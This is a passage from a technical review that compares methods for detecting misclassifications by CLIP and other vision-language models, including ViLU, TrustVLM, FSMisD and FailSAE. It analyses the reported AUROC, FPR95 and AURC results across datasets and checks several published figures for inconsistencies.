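Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU separately for each of 13 classification datasets, using CLIP with ViT-B/32. They also tested it on three web collections of captioned images, where CLIP picks the right caption out of 1,024. For comparison, they trained a network of the same kind that takes only the image embedding as input and predicts CLIP's loss, to represent ConfidNet and the loss-prediction methods. The table shows selected results in percent.

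| Test | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, image only | AUROC, ViLU | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, image only | FPR95, ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 52.1 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| Flowers102 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 | 68.0 | 38.3 | 5.1 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.2 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 59.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 |
| Food101 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 94.8 | 63.3 | 69.9 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet | 80.8 | 78.7 | 89.5 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 47.4 |
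| CC3M captions | 83.9 | 69.3 | 91.4 | 69.0 | 82.5 | 41.1 |
| CC12M captions | 88.8 | 74.4 | 95.2 | 58.8 | 76.5 | 25.2 |
| LAION-400M captions | 91.7 | 80.2 | 97.3 | 50.2 | 72.3 | 21.2 |

Averaged over the 13 classification datasets, FPR95 is 70.6% for MSP, about 57% for the image-only network and about 30% for ViLU. TrustVLM's stored prototypes hardly helped on Oxford Pets, but with enough labels, a trained predictor can detect many confusions between similar breeds from CLIP's own embeddings.

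ViLU also outperforms MSP on CC12M, where the vision-language model has the harder task of choosing among 32,768 captions. Its AUROC there is 91.1%, against 83.7% for MSP. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, ViLU raises ImageNet AUROC from 82.9% to 91.2%.

The training sets were large, though, and a developer with that many labels could also use them to improve CLIP's accuracy. With ViT-B/16, ViLU reaches an AUROC of 90.3% on ImageNet but leaves CLIP's accuracy at 66.7%. Together these give an AUGRC of about 77, where lower is better. FSMisD reaches 73.3 with 16 images per class, because it also makes CLIP more accurate. So tuning prompts on a few labels gives an operator a slightly better result than training an error predictor on the whole training set. A developer could try to do both, but tuning the prompts makes errors harder to collect, as explained below.

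### Which parts of ViLU matter

When the class list is fixed, the second and third vectors add no information, because the image embedding determines both the class CLIP predicts and the output of the cross-attention. A network given only the image embedding could in principle learn the same score, but in practice the extra vectors make it much easier to learn. The table shows AUROC in percent when Lafon and colleagues left out some of the inputs.

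| Inputs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 96.4 | 78.7 | 74.0 |
| Image and predicted class | 97.9 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Image and summary of all classes | 97.7 | 86.1 | 93.6 |
| All three | 98.3 | 89.5 | 95.2 |

The summary adds only 0.7 points on ImageNet once the network is given the predicted class, but 6.3 points on CC12M. CC12M's captions change with every batch, so the image alone doesn't determine which alternatives CLIP chose from. A developer with a fixed class list could leave out the cross-attention and lose little.

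Part of the ten-point gain on ImageNet from adding the predicted class may come from a change in the training target. The image-only row has the same ImageNet AUROC and FPR95 as the baseline that predicts CLIP's loss, so the two may be the same network. If they are, the next row changes the training target as well as adding the predicted class. In a separate test that used all three inputs throughout, the training target mattered a good deal.

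| Training target | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet | FPR95, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss, squared error | 95.1% | 30.4% | 84.8% | 64.4% |
| The same, weighted | 95.6% | 29.6% | 85.7% | 63.2% |
| Right or wrong | 97.7% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 48.4% |
| The same, weighted | 98.3% | 8.2% | 89.5% | 47.4% |

Corbière and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet reached an AUPR-Error of 49.94% when trained on the true class's probability and 47.95% when trained on right-or-wrong targets. They suggest that the probability gives the network finer information, which helps when there are few errors. Their classifier made few errors on its training images, whereas zero-shot CLIP makes many on ImageNet. The regression targets also differed, because ViLU's was the loss, which can take very large values that dominate a squared error. A developer with few labels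 is closer to Corbière and colleagues' situation, so the advantage ViLU got from right-or-wrong targets may not carry over.

### Errors are the scarce examples

The number of errors a predictor can learn from depends on the task. The counts below assume 16 labelled images per class. The accuracies in the last three rows are for zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16.

| Task | Accuracy | Labelled images | Expected errors |
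|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes that CLIP knows well | 90% | 160 | 16 |
| EuroSAT, ten classes | 42.1% | 160 | 93 |
| Flowers102, 102 classes | 67.4% | 1,632 | 533 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 66.7% | 16,000 | 5,331 |

Ten classes give 90 combinations of a true class and a different predicted class, so sixteen errors will leave most of them without an example. With one image per class, the developer has a 35% chance of seeing no errors.

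ViLU has far too many weights to train well on these examples. Its four layers have about 950,000, and the cross-attention adds nearly 790,000 if its matrices are square, whereas CoOp trains only 8,192 numbers. Lafon and colleagues also chose among three learning rates and four batch sizes, which requires labelled images too. Their smallest batch was 128 images, which is most of a 160-image sample.

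Lafon and colleagues report that ViLU needs 2.5% of ImageNet's training data to beat MSP on FPR95. That is about 32 images per class, twice the usual few-shot maximum, and it includes more than 10,000 errors. ViLU needed a smaller fraction on EuroSAT, where CLIP misclassifies more than half of the images. On a ten-class task with 90% accuracy, it would take about 100,000 labelled images to get 10,000 errors. ViLU might need fewer errors on such a task because there are fewer classes to confuse, but these results give no reason to expect it to work with the 16 or so errors that 16 images per class would supply.

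Dadalto and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on the same held-out predictions they used to fit Rel-U. It had a worse FPR95 than MSP in all four tests, from 37.3% against 32.7% for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 to 78.4% against 45.1% on CIFAR-100. The tests used ordinary classifiers rather than CLIP, but the network had more labelled predictions to train on than most few-shot developers would have.

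An error predictor can accept nearly every label even when it is trained on a large dataset. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained several predictors on ImageNet with standard losses, including ConfidNet's. These accepted almost all the correct labels, but also almost all the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to the large majority of correct labels. Their test used fixed thresholds, usually 0.5. A network that scores every prediction above 0.5 can still rank them well, so a better threshold would remove part of this failure.

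Fine-tuning a predictor already trained on many errors is more promising. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it with five labelled drawings per class from ImageNet-Sketch. FPR95 fell from 73.1% to 54.4%, compared with 70.9% for MSP. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, it fell from 54.8% to 52.7%, compared with 71.7% for MSP. With 1,000 classes, five images per class is still 5,000 images, and the predictor was first trained on all of ImageNet. Fine-tuning therefore helps a developer whose classes are already in a large labelled dataset. Someone with ten new classes would have to rely on a predictor trained on other classes. When Lafon and colleagues move ViLU to new datasets, they add MSP to its inputs.

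Another option is to train a much smaller predictor. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have about ten examples of the rarer outcome per input, so 16 errors would support one or two inputs. MSP and the similarity to the predicted class's prototype would be natural choices. TrustVLM already adds these two with equal weights, which need no training.

### When the model has seen the images before

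Zero-shot CLIP's errors on the developer's labelled images are typical of its errors on new images. This stops being true once the developer tunes class prompts on the labelled images, because training raises the probability of each image's true class and removes many of the errors. A tuned model might label 157 of the 160 images correctly but only 92% of new ones. The error predictor would then have only three errors to learn from, and some of those could come from mislabelled images.

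Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier, an ordinary network, was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of held-out ones. Prompt learning for CLIP trains far fewer parameters, so the gap should be smaller, though probably not zero.

One remedy is to keep some images out of the tuning and train the error predictor on those. Corbière and colleagues tried this with 10% of the training data. On CIFAR-100, the classifier made about 1,700 errors on the 5,000 held-out images, nearly as many as the roughly 2,000 it made on the other 45,000, and AUPR-Error rose slightly, from 73.68% to 73.85%. AUPR-Error fell on the other four datasets. It fell most on handwritten digits, from 57.34% to 33.41%, because the classifier was accurate and made very few errors on the small held-out set.

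With 160 images, holding out half would leave eight images per class for tuning and supply only about eight errors at 90% accuracy. Cross-fitting uses the images more fully. The developer splits the 16 images of each class into four groups of four, tunes the prompts on three groups, and records the predictions on the fourth. The developer repeats this until each group has been held out once. Every image then has a prediction from a model tuned without it, and about 16 of these predictions are errors. Finally, the developer tunes the prompts on all 160 images.

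This takes about four times as much computation as tuning once, since the four rounds each use three quarters of the images. The errors also come from four slightly weaker models rather than the final one, so they may be slightly more frequent and different in kind. Because the error predictor is trained on all 160 images, none are left for an unbiased test of the threshold.

### Making errors on purpose

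If errors are scarce, a developer can try to create them. FSMisD does this with crops during prompt learning. FailSAE, published in September 2026, trains its error predictor partly on errors that Ma and colleagues created by distorting or tampering with images and keeping the ones that CLIP then mislabelled.

FailSAE's predictor uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a list of 49,152 numbers, most of them zero. Many of these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts, such as acoustic guitars or pool tables, and the predictor uses the 300 most active. Training starts with the autoencoder alone on ImageNet images, then the predictor, then both together. On the ImageNet test, AUROC was 81.4%, against 64.6% for a version that used the raw embeddings and 70.2% without the joint training. The features also help to explain errors. Of the 1,000 features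 most often active across correctly labelled images, 703 were specific to particular classes, compared with 586 for errors on undistorted images.

It is unclear how well FailSAE would do against the other detectors, because Ma and colleagues don't compare it with MSP or ViLU. Its 81.4% isn't comparable with ViLU's 89.5%, since its test set mixes ordinary, distorted and attacked images. FailSAE beat an earlier error predictor, SuperMentor, which reached 77.6%, and one trained with Luo and colleagues' loss, which reached 75.4%. Its results also depend on the encoder. With three other models, including the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, its ImageNet AUROC was between 70.5% and 75.0%.

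Ma and colleagues used far more labels than a few-shot developer has, but distorting images to produce more errors would also work on a small sample. Four distorted copies of each of 160 images make 640 new pictures, and if CLIP labels 70% of them correctly, the developer gains 192 errors. But these would all come from the same 160 scenes, and a predictor could identify most of them just by learning that CLIP often mislabels blurred pictures, which wouldn't help with a sharp photograph of an American Eskimo dog. To test whether the extra errors help, the developer could train one predictor with them and one without, then compare the two on undistorted images only.

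## Whether one detector can serve many datasets and tasks

Most of the detectors in the last three sections learn from labelled images of the task they will be used for. Zeng and colleagues call theirs "general-purpose". If a detector did work on every task, developers could edit a class list without collecting new labels or refitting the detector. They also wouldn't need to know beforehand how accurate the model is on a task, which is the difficulty Lafon and colleagues raise about MSP.

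Some detectors are easy to refit to a new dataset. Older methods retrain a whole network for each dataset, but refitting TrustVLM only means embedding a few images per class and averaging the embeddings. Most of the work is labelling those images, and a developer needs some labelled images anyway to set a threshold.

"General-purpose" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them says little about the others:

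- The same recipe works on many datasets if the developer refits it on each one.
- A detector fitted to some classes still works when images of those classes look different.
- A detector still works on a new class list without refitting.
- A detector flags images from outside the class list as well as wrong labels.
- The approach works for tasks other than choosing a class name.

### One recipe, refitted for each dataset

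TrustVLM has the broadest evidence for working with few labels. With DINOv2 prototypes built from 16 images per class, it beats MSP on both AUROC and FPR95 on all ten smaller datasets that Dong and colleagues tested. The AUROC gain is only about 0.1 points on Stanford Cars and Oxford Pets. On Stanford Cars, its AURC is slightly worse than MSP's (137.54 against 136.27).

The best encoder for the prototypes depends on the dataset. On Stanford Cars, CLIP's own encoder gives an AUROC of 83.67% and DINOv2 gives 82.05%. On Oxford Pets, MoCo v2 does best, with 90.38%. A developer who can't tell in advance which encoder will suit a task can add the similarities from two of them. Using both CLIP's encoder and DINOv2 raised AUROC from 95.05% to 95.94% on Flowers102 and from 90.21% to 91.04% on UCF101, a dataset of human actions.

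TrustVLM also tolerates changes to the class prompt. When Dong and colleagues replaced "A photo of a" with "An image of a", AUROC rose on all three datasets they tried, by 0.5 points on Flowers102, 1.8 on FGVC Aircraft and 2.9 on Caltech101. They report no MSP results for the new wording, so the improvement may come entirely from the MSP half of the score.

ViLU and the Gaussian method of Lin and colleagues also beat MSP on every dataset in their main tests, but they used full training sets. FSMisD has the narrowest evidence of the four. Zeng and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ImageNet variants and CIFAR, but not on textures, satellite images or other specialised datasets.

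### The same classes in changed images

Several datasets show ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar forms. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, ImageNet-R artistic pictures, ImageNet-Sketch drawings, ImageNet-C artificially corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-A natural photographs that a standard ResNet-50 often mislabels.

The table gives FSMisD's results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R with 16 labelled images per class. The MSP rows come from Dong and colleagues and use no labelled images. Zeng and colleagues omit accuracy from their table, so the accuracies for the three tuned methods are calculated from the difference between AURC and E-AURC, which depends only on the error rate.

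| Dataset | Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | MSP | 76.07% | 77.76% | 315.99 | 47.9% |
| ImageNet-A | CoOp | 77.21% | 75.65% | 284.30 | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-A | LoCoOp | 76.93% | 74.48% | 287.35 | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-A | FSMisD | 77.38% | 74.38% | 280.36 | 50.7% |
| ImageNet-R | MSP | 87.46% | 59.43% | 75.47 | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-R | CoOp | 88.27% | 57.80% | 65.16 | 75.8% |
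| ImageNet-R | LoCoOp | 87.90% | 57.30% | 64.27 | 76.0% |
| ImageNet-R | FSMisD | 88.41% | 56.34% | 62.62 | 76.4% |

Prompt tuning still helps on these images. FSMisD's AUROC is 1.3 points above MSP's on ImageNet-A and about 1 point above it on ImageNet-R, roughly half the gain on ImageNet. CoOp achieves most of this gain, with an AUROC only 0.17 points below FSMisD's on ImageNet-A and 0.14 points below it on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A has only 7,500 images, so the standard error of a single AUROC there is about half a point. With four images per class, LoCoOp has a slightly better FPR95 than FSMisD on ImageNet-A (76.59% against 76.71%).

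The zero-shot baseline's result on ImageNet-A also looks odd. Its FPR95 is 70.29%, better than any of the tuned methods, while Dong and colleagues report 77% to 78% for the same encoder with either MSP or MCM.

### A check on the ImageNet-Sketch results

Zeng and colleagues report that FSMisD also works on drawings, with an AURC of 100.89 and an E-AURC of 57.18 at 16 images per class. The difference is 43.71, which is what a perfect ranking would score. The formula for a perfect ranking gives that value at an error rate $r$ of 0.2807:

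$$1000\,\bigl[\,0.2807 + 0.7193 \ln 0.7193\,\bigr] \approx 43.7$$

FSMisD must have labelled 71.9% of the test images correctly. But Dong and colleagues report that untuned CLIP with the same image encoder labels only 45.67% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 185.4, so no confidence score could bring it down to 100.89.

Tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points, since it raised accuracy on ImageNet by about five points. Dong and colleagues trained prototypes on drawings from ImageNet-Sketch itself and also used DINOv2, but reached only 58.20% accuracy.

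The results do match those for ordinary ImageNet photographs, for all three methods.

| Method, 16 images per class | AURC, ImageNet | AURC, "Sketch" | Accuracy, ImageNet | Implied accuracy, "Sketch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 104.04 | 104.57 | 71.44% | 71.3% |
| LoCoOp | 109.73 | 109.81 | 71.02% | 71.0% |
| FSMisD | 100.56 | 100.89 | 72.01% | 71.9% |

The rows for four images per class match just as closely. Most likely, somebody ran the few-shot tests on ordinary photographs by mistake, perhaps by loading the wrong folder. The zero-shot row implies an accuracy of 60.4%, which fits neither dataset.

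The AUROC in the FSMisD row is also suspicious on its own. It is 84.03%, 1.15 points above CoOp's, a gain that Zeng and colleagues highlight. On ImageNet the gain was only 0.24 points, but FSMisD's lead in E-AURC is almost the same in both tests (1.73 and 1.64), so the AUROC may be a typo. Until someone reruns the test, these rows are not evidence of how FSMisD performs on drawings.

### What "correct" can mean on ImageNet-O

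ImageNet-O contains images whose true classes are missing from ImageNet's class list. If CLIP has to choose from that list, all its answers are wrong, and AUROC is undefined because there are no correct predictions to compare with the errors.

Zeng and colleagues nevertheless report that FSMisD and CoOp have the same AUROC on ImageNet-O, 76.21%, and that FSMisD has a lower FPR95 (72.39% against 78.39%). The difference between AURC and E-AURC implies that FSMisD labelled 43.6% of the images correctly. Zeng and colleagues don't say what counts as a correct label for this dataset, but there are at least three possibilities.

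- They may have given CLIP the true class names of these images. The images would then belong to the class list, and the test would be ordinary error detection on different classes.
- They may have compared CLIP's answer with an ImageNet class name attached to each image, for example as a folder name. A "correct" answer would then be a mistake that happens to match the folder, and a detector would get credit for trusting it.
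- They may have added ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted every outside image as an error. This fits the numbers poorly, because CoOp is more accurate than LoCoOp on ImageNet but less accurate here (42.0% against 43.1%).

A better FPR95 would show an improvement under the first definition but be meaningless under the second, so the results can't support a claim about wrong labels or about outside images.

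### Prototypes from ordinary photographs

ImageNet's variants have no training images, so in their main test Dong and colleagues took the prototypes from each variant's test set and tested on the remaining images. This is a fair few-shot test for a developer who can label some of the changed images, but it doesn't show what happens when the images change unexpectedly. A separate test covers that case by taking prototypes only from ImageNet photographs.

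The table gives TrustVLM's gains over MSP in both tests. The last two columns, which apply to the test with ImageNet prototypes, give the error rate among accepted labels at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct labels.

| Test images | AUROC gain, prototypes from the test set | AUROC gain, ImageNet prototypes | Accepted labels that are wrong, MSP | Accepted labels that are wrong, TrustVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
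| ImageNet-V2 | +1.55 | +1.73 | 32.5% | 30.5% |
| ImageNet-R | +0.53 | +0.23 | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +3.61 | +1.58 | 46.4% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet-A | +2.47 | −0.20 | 47.1% | 47.0% |

Photographs can serve as prototypes for classifying drawings, but drawings work better as prototypes. On ImageNet-A, the gain disappears, and AURC is worse than with MSP (324.07 against 315.99). Dong and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 1.07 points for ImageNet prototypes, but that average includes ImageNet itself. The average gain over the four changed datasets alone is about 0.8 points.

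ImageNet-V2 is the exception, because prototypes from its own images did slightly worse. It has only ten images per class, so its prototypes must average fewer than the usual 16. Its photographs also resemble ImageNet's, so using them gains less.

The error rates matter more to an operator than the gains. CLIP mislabels more than half of the drawings, so almost half of the labels that either detector accepts are wrong.

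In practice the result could be worse, because this calculation resets the threshold using labels for the changed images. Suppose that drawings lower every similarity to a prototype by 0.20. AUROC and FPR95 stay the same, but a correct label that would have scored 1.55 now scores 1.35, and the detector wrongly rejects it if the threshold is still 1.50. A developer who expects changed images therefore needs to test the old threshold on them.

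### When the reference images mislead

Lin and colleagues built their Gaussians from ImageNet's full training set and tested them on three variants. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.30 | 81.48 | 76.14 |
| TrustVLM, rerun | 83.03 | 82.12 | 64.28 |
| Gaussian, diagonal covariance | 85.32 | 83.51 | 70.34 |
| Gaussian, full covariance | 86.19 | 82.45 | 68.83 |

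The Gaussian method keeps most of its advantage on new photographs and a little of it on corrupted ones. On ImageNet-A, it ranks predictions much worse than MSP does. This failure barely shows in FPR95, which is 78.38% for the Gaussian method with full covariance and 77.74% for MSP.

The diagonal covariance does better than the full covariance on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. The full covariance describes the shape of each class in more detail, including directions in which ImageNet's photographs hardly vary. If corrupted or unusual images vary in those directions, the method will treat many correctly labelled ones as atypical.

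ImageNet-A is particularly hard for any method that compares images with typical examples. Its photographs were chosen because a classifier mislabelled them, so they tend to look unlike their own class and may look like another. Suppose a photograph of a husky lying on a sofa looks more like a typical polar bear than a typical husky. Comparing it with reference images will then support CLIP's label if it is wrongly "polar bear" and count against it if it is correctly "husky".

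The 64.28% for TrustVLM is far below the 75.87% that Dong and colleagues report with ImageNet prototypes. As in the main comparison, Lin and colleagues probably ran the version of TrustVLM that also changes the labels. Their area under the precision-recall curve falls from 74.63% for MSP to 49.53% for TrustVLM. This is a larger drop than the change in ranking alone would suggest, so accuracy probably fell too, which is consistent with changed labels. TrustVLM therefore does lose to MSP on ImageNet-A, but by a small margin, while the Gaussian method loses by over seven points.

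Backgrounds can mislead a prototype in a similar way. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training images show water birds over water and land birds over land, so a prototype for "water bird" partly represents water. If CLIP mislabels a land bird at a lake as a water bird, the prototype will support the mistake.

Dong and colleagues write that TrustVLM still beats MSP with prototypes from these biased training images, but by a smaller margin than with prototypes from the test images. Their published figures are for the test-image prototypes, with which TrustVLM raises AUROC from 76.65% to 79.80% and lowers FPR95 from 84.35% to 76.57%. They conclude that their method is robust as long as the prototypes and the new images come from the same source. This condition excludes the change between training and test images that Waterbirds is meant to test.

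Trained error predictors follow a similar pattern. Without fine-tuning, ViLU's ImageNet predictor beat MSP on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-Sketch. The version that uses only the image embedding did worse than MSP on both, with an FPR95 of 77.3% on ImageNet-V2 and 86.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. The class embeddings seem to help the predictor transfer to other datasets, but not enough to beat MSP on sketches.

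### New class lists without refitting

If a developer adds a class, MSP needs only the class name, while TrustVLM and the Gaussian method need labelled images of the class. ViLU can score any list of class names, but for the new class it has to apply what it learned about other classes.

Lin and colleagues tested a milder change with their two lists of broader names for ImageNet's classes, derived from WordNet, a database of related words. "Siberian husky" might become "sled dog". The reference images keep their original labels, so the method estimates which of them belong to each new name. It chooses the $K$ old names whose text embeddings are most similar to the new one's and builds a Gaussian from their images.

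The guess can go wrong. If the two names closest to "sled dog" are "Siberian husky" and "dogsled", the Gaussian for a breed will include photographs of sleds. The paper's rule sets $K$ to the number of old names divided by the number of new ones, rounded down. This gives 1 for 548 classes, but Lin and colleagues used 2 in their experiment.

| Score | AUROC, 548 classes | FPR95, 548 classes | AUROC, 299 classes | FPR95, 299 classes |
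|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.78% | 81.05% | 67.89% | 82.73% |
| TrustVLM, adapted | 74.00% | 87.40% | 68.06% | 91.99% |
| Gaussian, full covariance | 77.34% | 75.18% | 70.64% | 80.83% |

The Gaussian method is still better than MSP on both lists, so it can help even when the names and reference images match imperfectly. The practical value is small, however, because CLIP labels fewer than a third of the images correctly even with 548 classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct labels, 62% of the labels the Gaussian method accepts are wrong, compared with 64% for MSP. The test also reuses the classes that supplied the references, so it doesn't show how the method would handle a class with no labelled images.

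Lafon and colleagues come closer to a detector that needs no refitting. They trained ViLU, with MSP as an extra input, on the web captions of CC12M and applied it to 12 classification datasets. They trained a second version on the combined training sets of all 12 datasets, with each class name turned into a simple caption. The table shows MSP's FPR95 in percent and how many points each version of ViLU changes it by. A negative change is an improvement.

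| Dataset | FPR95, MSP | Change, ViLU trained on web captions | Change, ViLU trained on all 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 68.7 | −19.9 | +2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3 | −7.4 | −17.0 |
| UCF101 | 68.9 | −5.1 | −23.5 |
| SUN397 | 75.9 | −3.2 | +5.1 |
| EuroSAT | 87.6 | −1.9 | +3.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 59.9 | −1.8 | +12.2 |
| Flowers102 | 68.0 | −0.6 | −22.1 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 82.9 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
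| DTD | 77.9 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | +2.1 | −20.2 |
| Food101 | 63.3 | +4.1 | −27.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 73.4 | +10.7 | +3.0 |
| Average | 70.5 | −1.9 | −7.4 |

The caption-trained version beats MSP on eight of the 12 datasets, not on all of them as stated in the paper's text. Its average gain of 1.9 points depends heavily on Caltech101, and the average over the other 11 datasets is only 0.3 points. On Stanford Cars, the predictor is almost 11 points worse than MSP. When Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on each dataset separately, its average FPR95 was about 30%, so moving the predictor to new datasets loses nearly all of its advantage.

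The predictor trained on all 12 datasets is the most direct test of a single detector. Its training data included images from every dataset in the table, so the results don't test it on new classes. Even so, it does worse than MSP on five of the datasets. On Oxford Pets, its FPR95 is 72.1%, compared with 24.5% for a predictor trained on pets alone. On Flowers102, the figures are 45.9% and 5.1%.

One possible reason is that ViLU is trained to choose among the captions in a batch. If a batch mixes pets with aircraft, food and satellite images, most of the wrong captions are easy to rule out, so the predictor is trained less on telling similar breeds apart. Lafon and colleagues conclude that covering the target classes in training improves transfer. That holds on average, but a developer with enough labels to train on a dataset would get far better results from a predictor trained for that dataset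 alone.

ViLU can work with a changing list of candidates. In the caption-matching test on CC12M, each batch brings new captions, and the same predictor handles between 128 and 32,768 candidates. Its FPR95 rises from 25.2% with 1,024 candidates to 39.9% with 32,768, while MSP's rises from 58.8% to 67.0%. But these captions and images come from the same collection as the training data, and ViLU has trouble when the kind of image and the kind of distinction change together.

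The same contrast appears on EuroSAT, the only satellite dataset in these four methods' tests. TrustVLM lowered FPR95 from 80.65% to 53.52% using 16 labelled images per class, while the caption-trained ViLU, without refitting, lowered it by only two points.

None of the four papers tests medical images. BioMedCLIP was overconfident and MedCLIP underconfident on the same chest X-ray task, so a threshold set for one medical model might be badly wrong for another, even when the class list stays the same.

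### Wrong labels and outside images together

In use, a detector will receive images from outside the class list as well as wrong labels, and an operator would like it to flag both. Dong and colleagues say that handling both with one method is a promising direction for future research. LoCoOp is not yet such a method, because it is better than CoOp at finding images from outside the class list but worse at finding wrong labels on ImageNet.

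The results for FSMisD are more encouraging. It finds ImageNet errors slightly better than CoOp does, and Zeng and colleagues also tested it on four sets of outside images. In those tests, FPR95 is the share of outside images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images.

| Outside images | Zero-shot baseline | CoOp | FSMisD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 32.86% | 53.19% | 35.19% |
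| SUN (scenes) | 38.18% | 38.05% | 33.74% |
| Places (scenes) | 43.84% | 43.41% | 40.82% |
| Textures | 59.39% | 47.89% | 46.59% |
| Average | 43.56% | 45.64% | 39.08% |

FSMisD has the best average. Its crops may help, since a crop that shows only background resembles an image with none of the listed objects. But most of its gain over the zero-shot baseline comes from textures, and it does slightly worse than the baseline on iNaturalist.

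The comparison also leaves out LoCoOp, the method designed for this task. The LoCoOp paper reports an average of 33.98% for LoCoOp and 36.83% for CoOp, but that CoOp figure is almost nine points better than the one in the table. The two papers' results for CoOp differ too much to show whether FSMisD or LoCoOp is better at finding outside images.

Good results on separate tests for wrong labels and outside images don't show that one detector can find both, because the tests use different thresholds. The threshold for outside images accepts 95% of all ImageNet images, whether their labels are right or wrong, and rejects only 5%. FSMisD mislabels 28% of ImageNet images. Even if every rejected image were mislabelled, the threshold would still accept at least 23 of those 28 percentage points, or 82% of the wrong labels.

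The two tasks also favour different temperatures. Zeng and colleagues give a default temperature of 1. At that temperature, their zero-shot score is the same as MCM, which is better suited to detecting outside images than wrong labels.

One solution is to use two scores and accept a label only if both pass their thresholds. If each threshold rejects 2.5% of the correct labels, the pair rejects at most 5%. Another solution is to use a single score that can detect both problems. In the earlier example, CLIP called a bicycle a husky with 95% probability. If the bicycle's similarity to the husky prototype is 0.20, its TrustVLM score is 1.15. The American Eskimo dog scored 1.43 and the real husky 1.55, so a threshold of 1.50 flags both mistakes. These values are invented, and a proper test would apply a single rule to a mix of correct labels, wrong labels and outside images.

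### Captions, and objects in boxes

Caption matching is the easiest extension because the model still picks one text from a list. ViLU detects errors in this task better than MSP does. However, some matches counted as errors may be good answers. With 32,768 candidates, another image's caption may describe a photograph as well as its own, just as two ImageNet names can fit one picture.

Moving to object detection is a bigger step. An open-vocabulary object detector takes a text such as "a dog", draws boxes around the matching objects, and gives each box a confidence based on how well that region matches the text. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) studied whether this confidence shows that a box overlaps enough with the real object in three such systems (GroundingDINO, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World). Their question was about the box's position,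 not whether its label is wrong, so the evidence for misclassification detection is indirect.

The experiment used 640 pairs of images and categories from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, and kept the query fixed. GroundingDINO's average confidence was 0.180 for objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, 0.317 for medium ones, and 0.520 for objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels. Confidence rose with object size in all three systems, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.64. On LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories, GroundingDINO's correlation was 0.37 overall and 0.49 for rare categories.

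Soon and Hsieh explain this by averaging. A region's embedding combines information from all its pixels, so a small region gives a noisier direction and a lower cosine with the text. If $\theta$ is the angle between the region and the text without noise, $a$ is the area in pixels and $\kappa$ measures the noise, the expected confidence is roughly

$$E[s \mid a] \approx \cos\theta\left(1 - \frac{\kappa}{2a}\right).$$

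With $\kappa = 200$, for example, confidence falls by 25% for an object of 20 × 20 pixels and by 1% for one of 100 × 100 pixels. The formula therefore predicts the largest change among small objects. But the observed increase was larger from medium to large objects (0.203) than from small to medium ones (0.137). Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, and smaller objects may also be harder to recognise.

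Confidence also depends on the wording of the query. For the same large objects, it averaged 0.403 when the query was the category's name and 0.194 when it was "an object". If a list contains both "dog" and "animal", a single threshold would therefore be harder for "animal" to meet.

Size causes the same difficulty. A threshold of 0.476 finds half of the large objects, but it has to drop to 0.129 to find half of the small ones. Choosing the best threshold for each size raised F1 by 0.102 for large objects but by only 0.001 for small ones. Among small objects, confidence apparently separates good boxes from bad ones poorly, which no choice of threshold can fix.

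Soon and Hsieh also tried raising the confidence of smaller objects with a temperature for each size group, which changes a small object's confidence from 0.10 to about 0.17. In images with both small and large objects, the percentage of small objects that appeared in the top ten results rose from 34.7% to 41.5%. But average precision over the full ranking fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because more false boxes also moved up. The link between size and confidence is therefore only partly a bias. Large boxes are also more often right, so a correction that removes the link discards some useful information.

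## Wrong labels from models that answer in text

A generative vision-language model, such as Qwen3-VL or Gemma 3, receives an image and a question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A developer can ask "What breed is this dog?" without supplying class names, but then the model doesn't calculate a probability for each class, so there is no MSP to use.

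### What counts as one label

Without a class list, the model might answer "husky", "Siberian husky" or "a white dog". The last answer can be true without naming a breed, so the developer needs a rule for what counts as an error. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), another model compared each answer with the benchmark's reference answer. It agreed with a human on 297 of 300 answers and rejected three that the human accepted.

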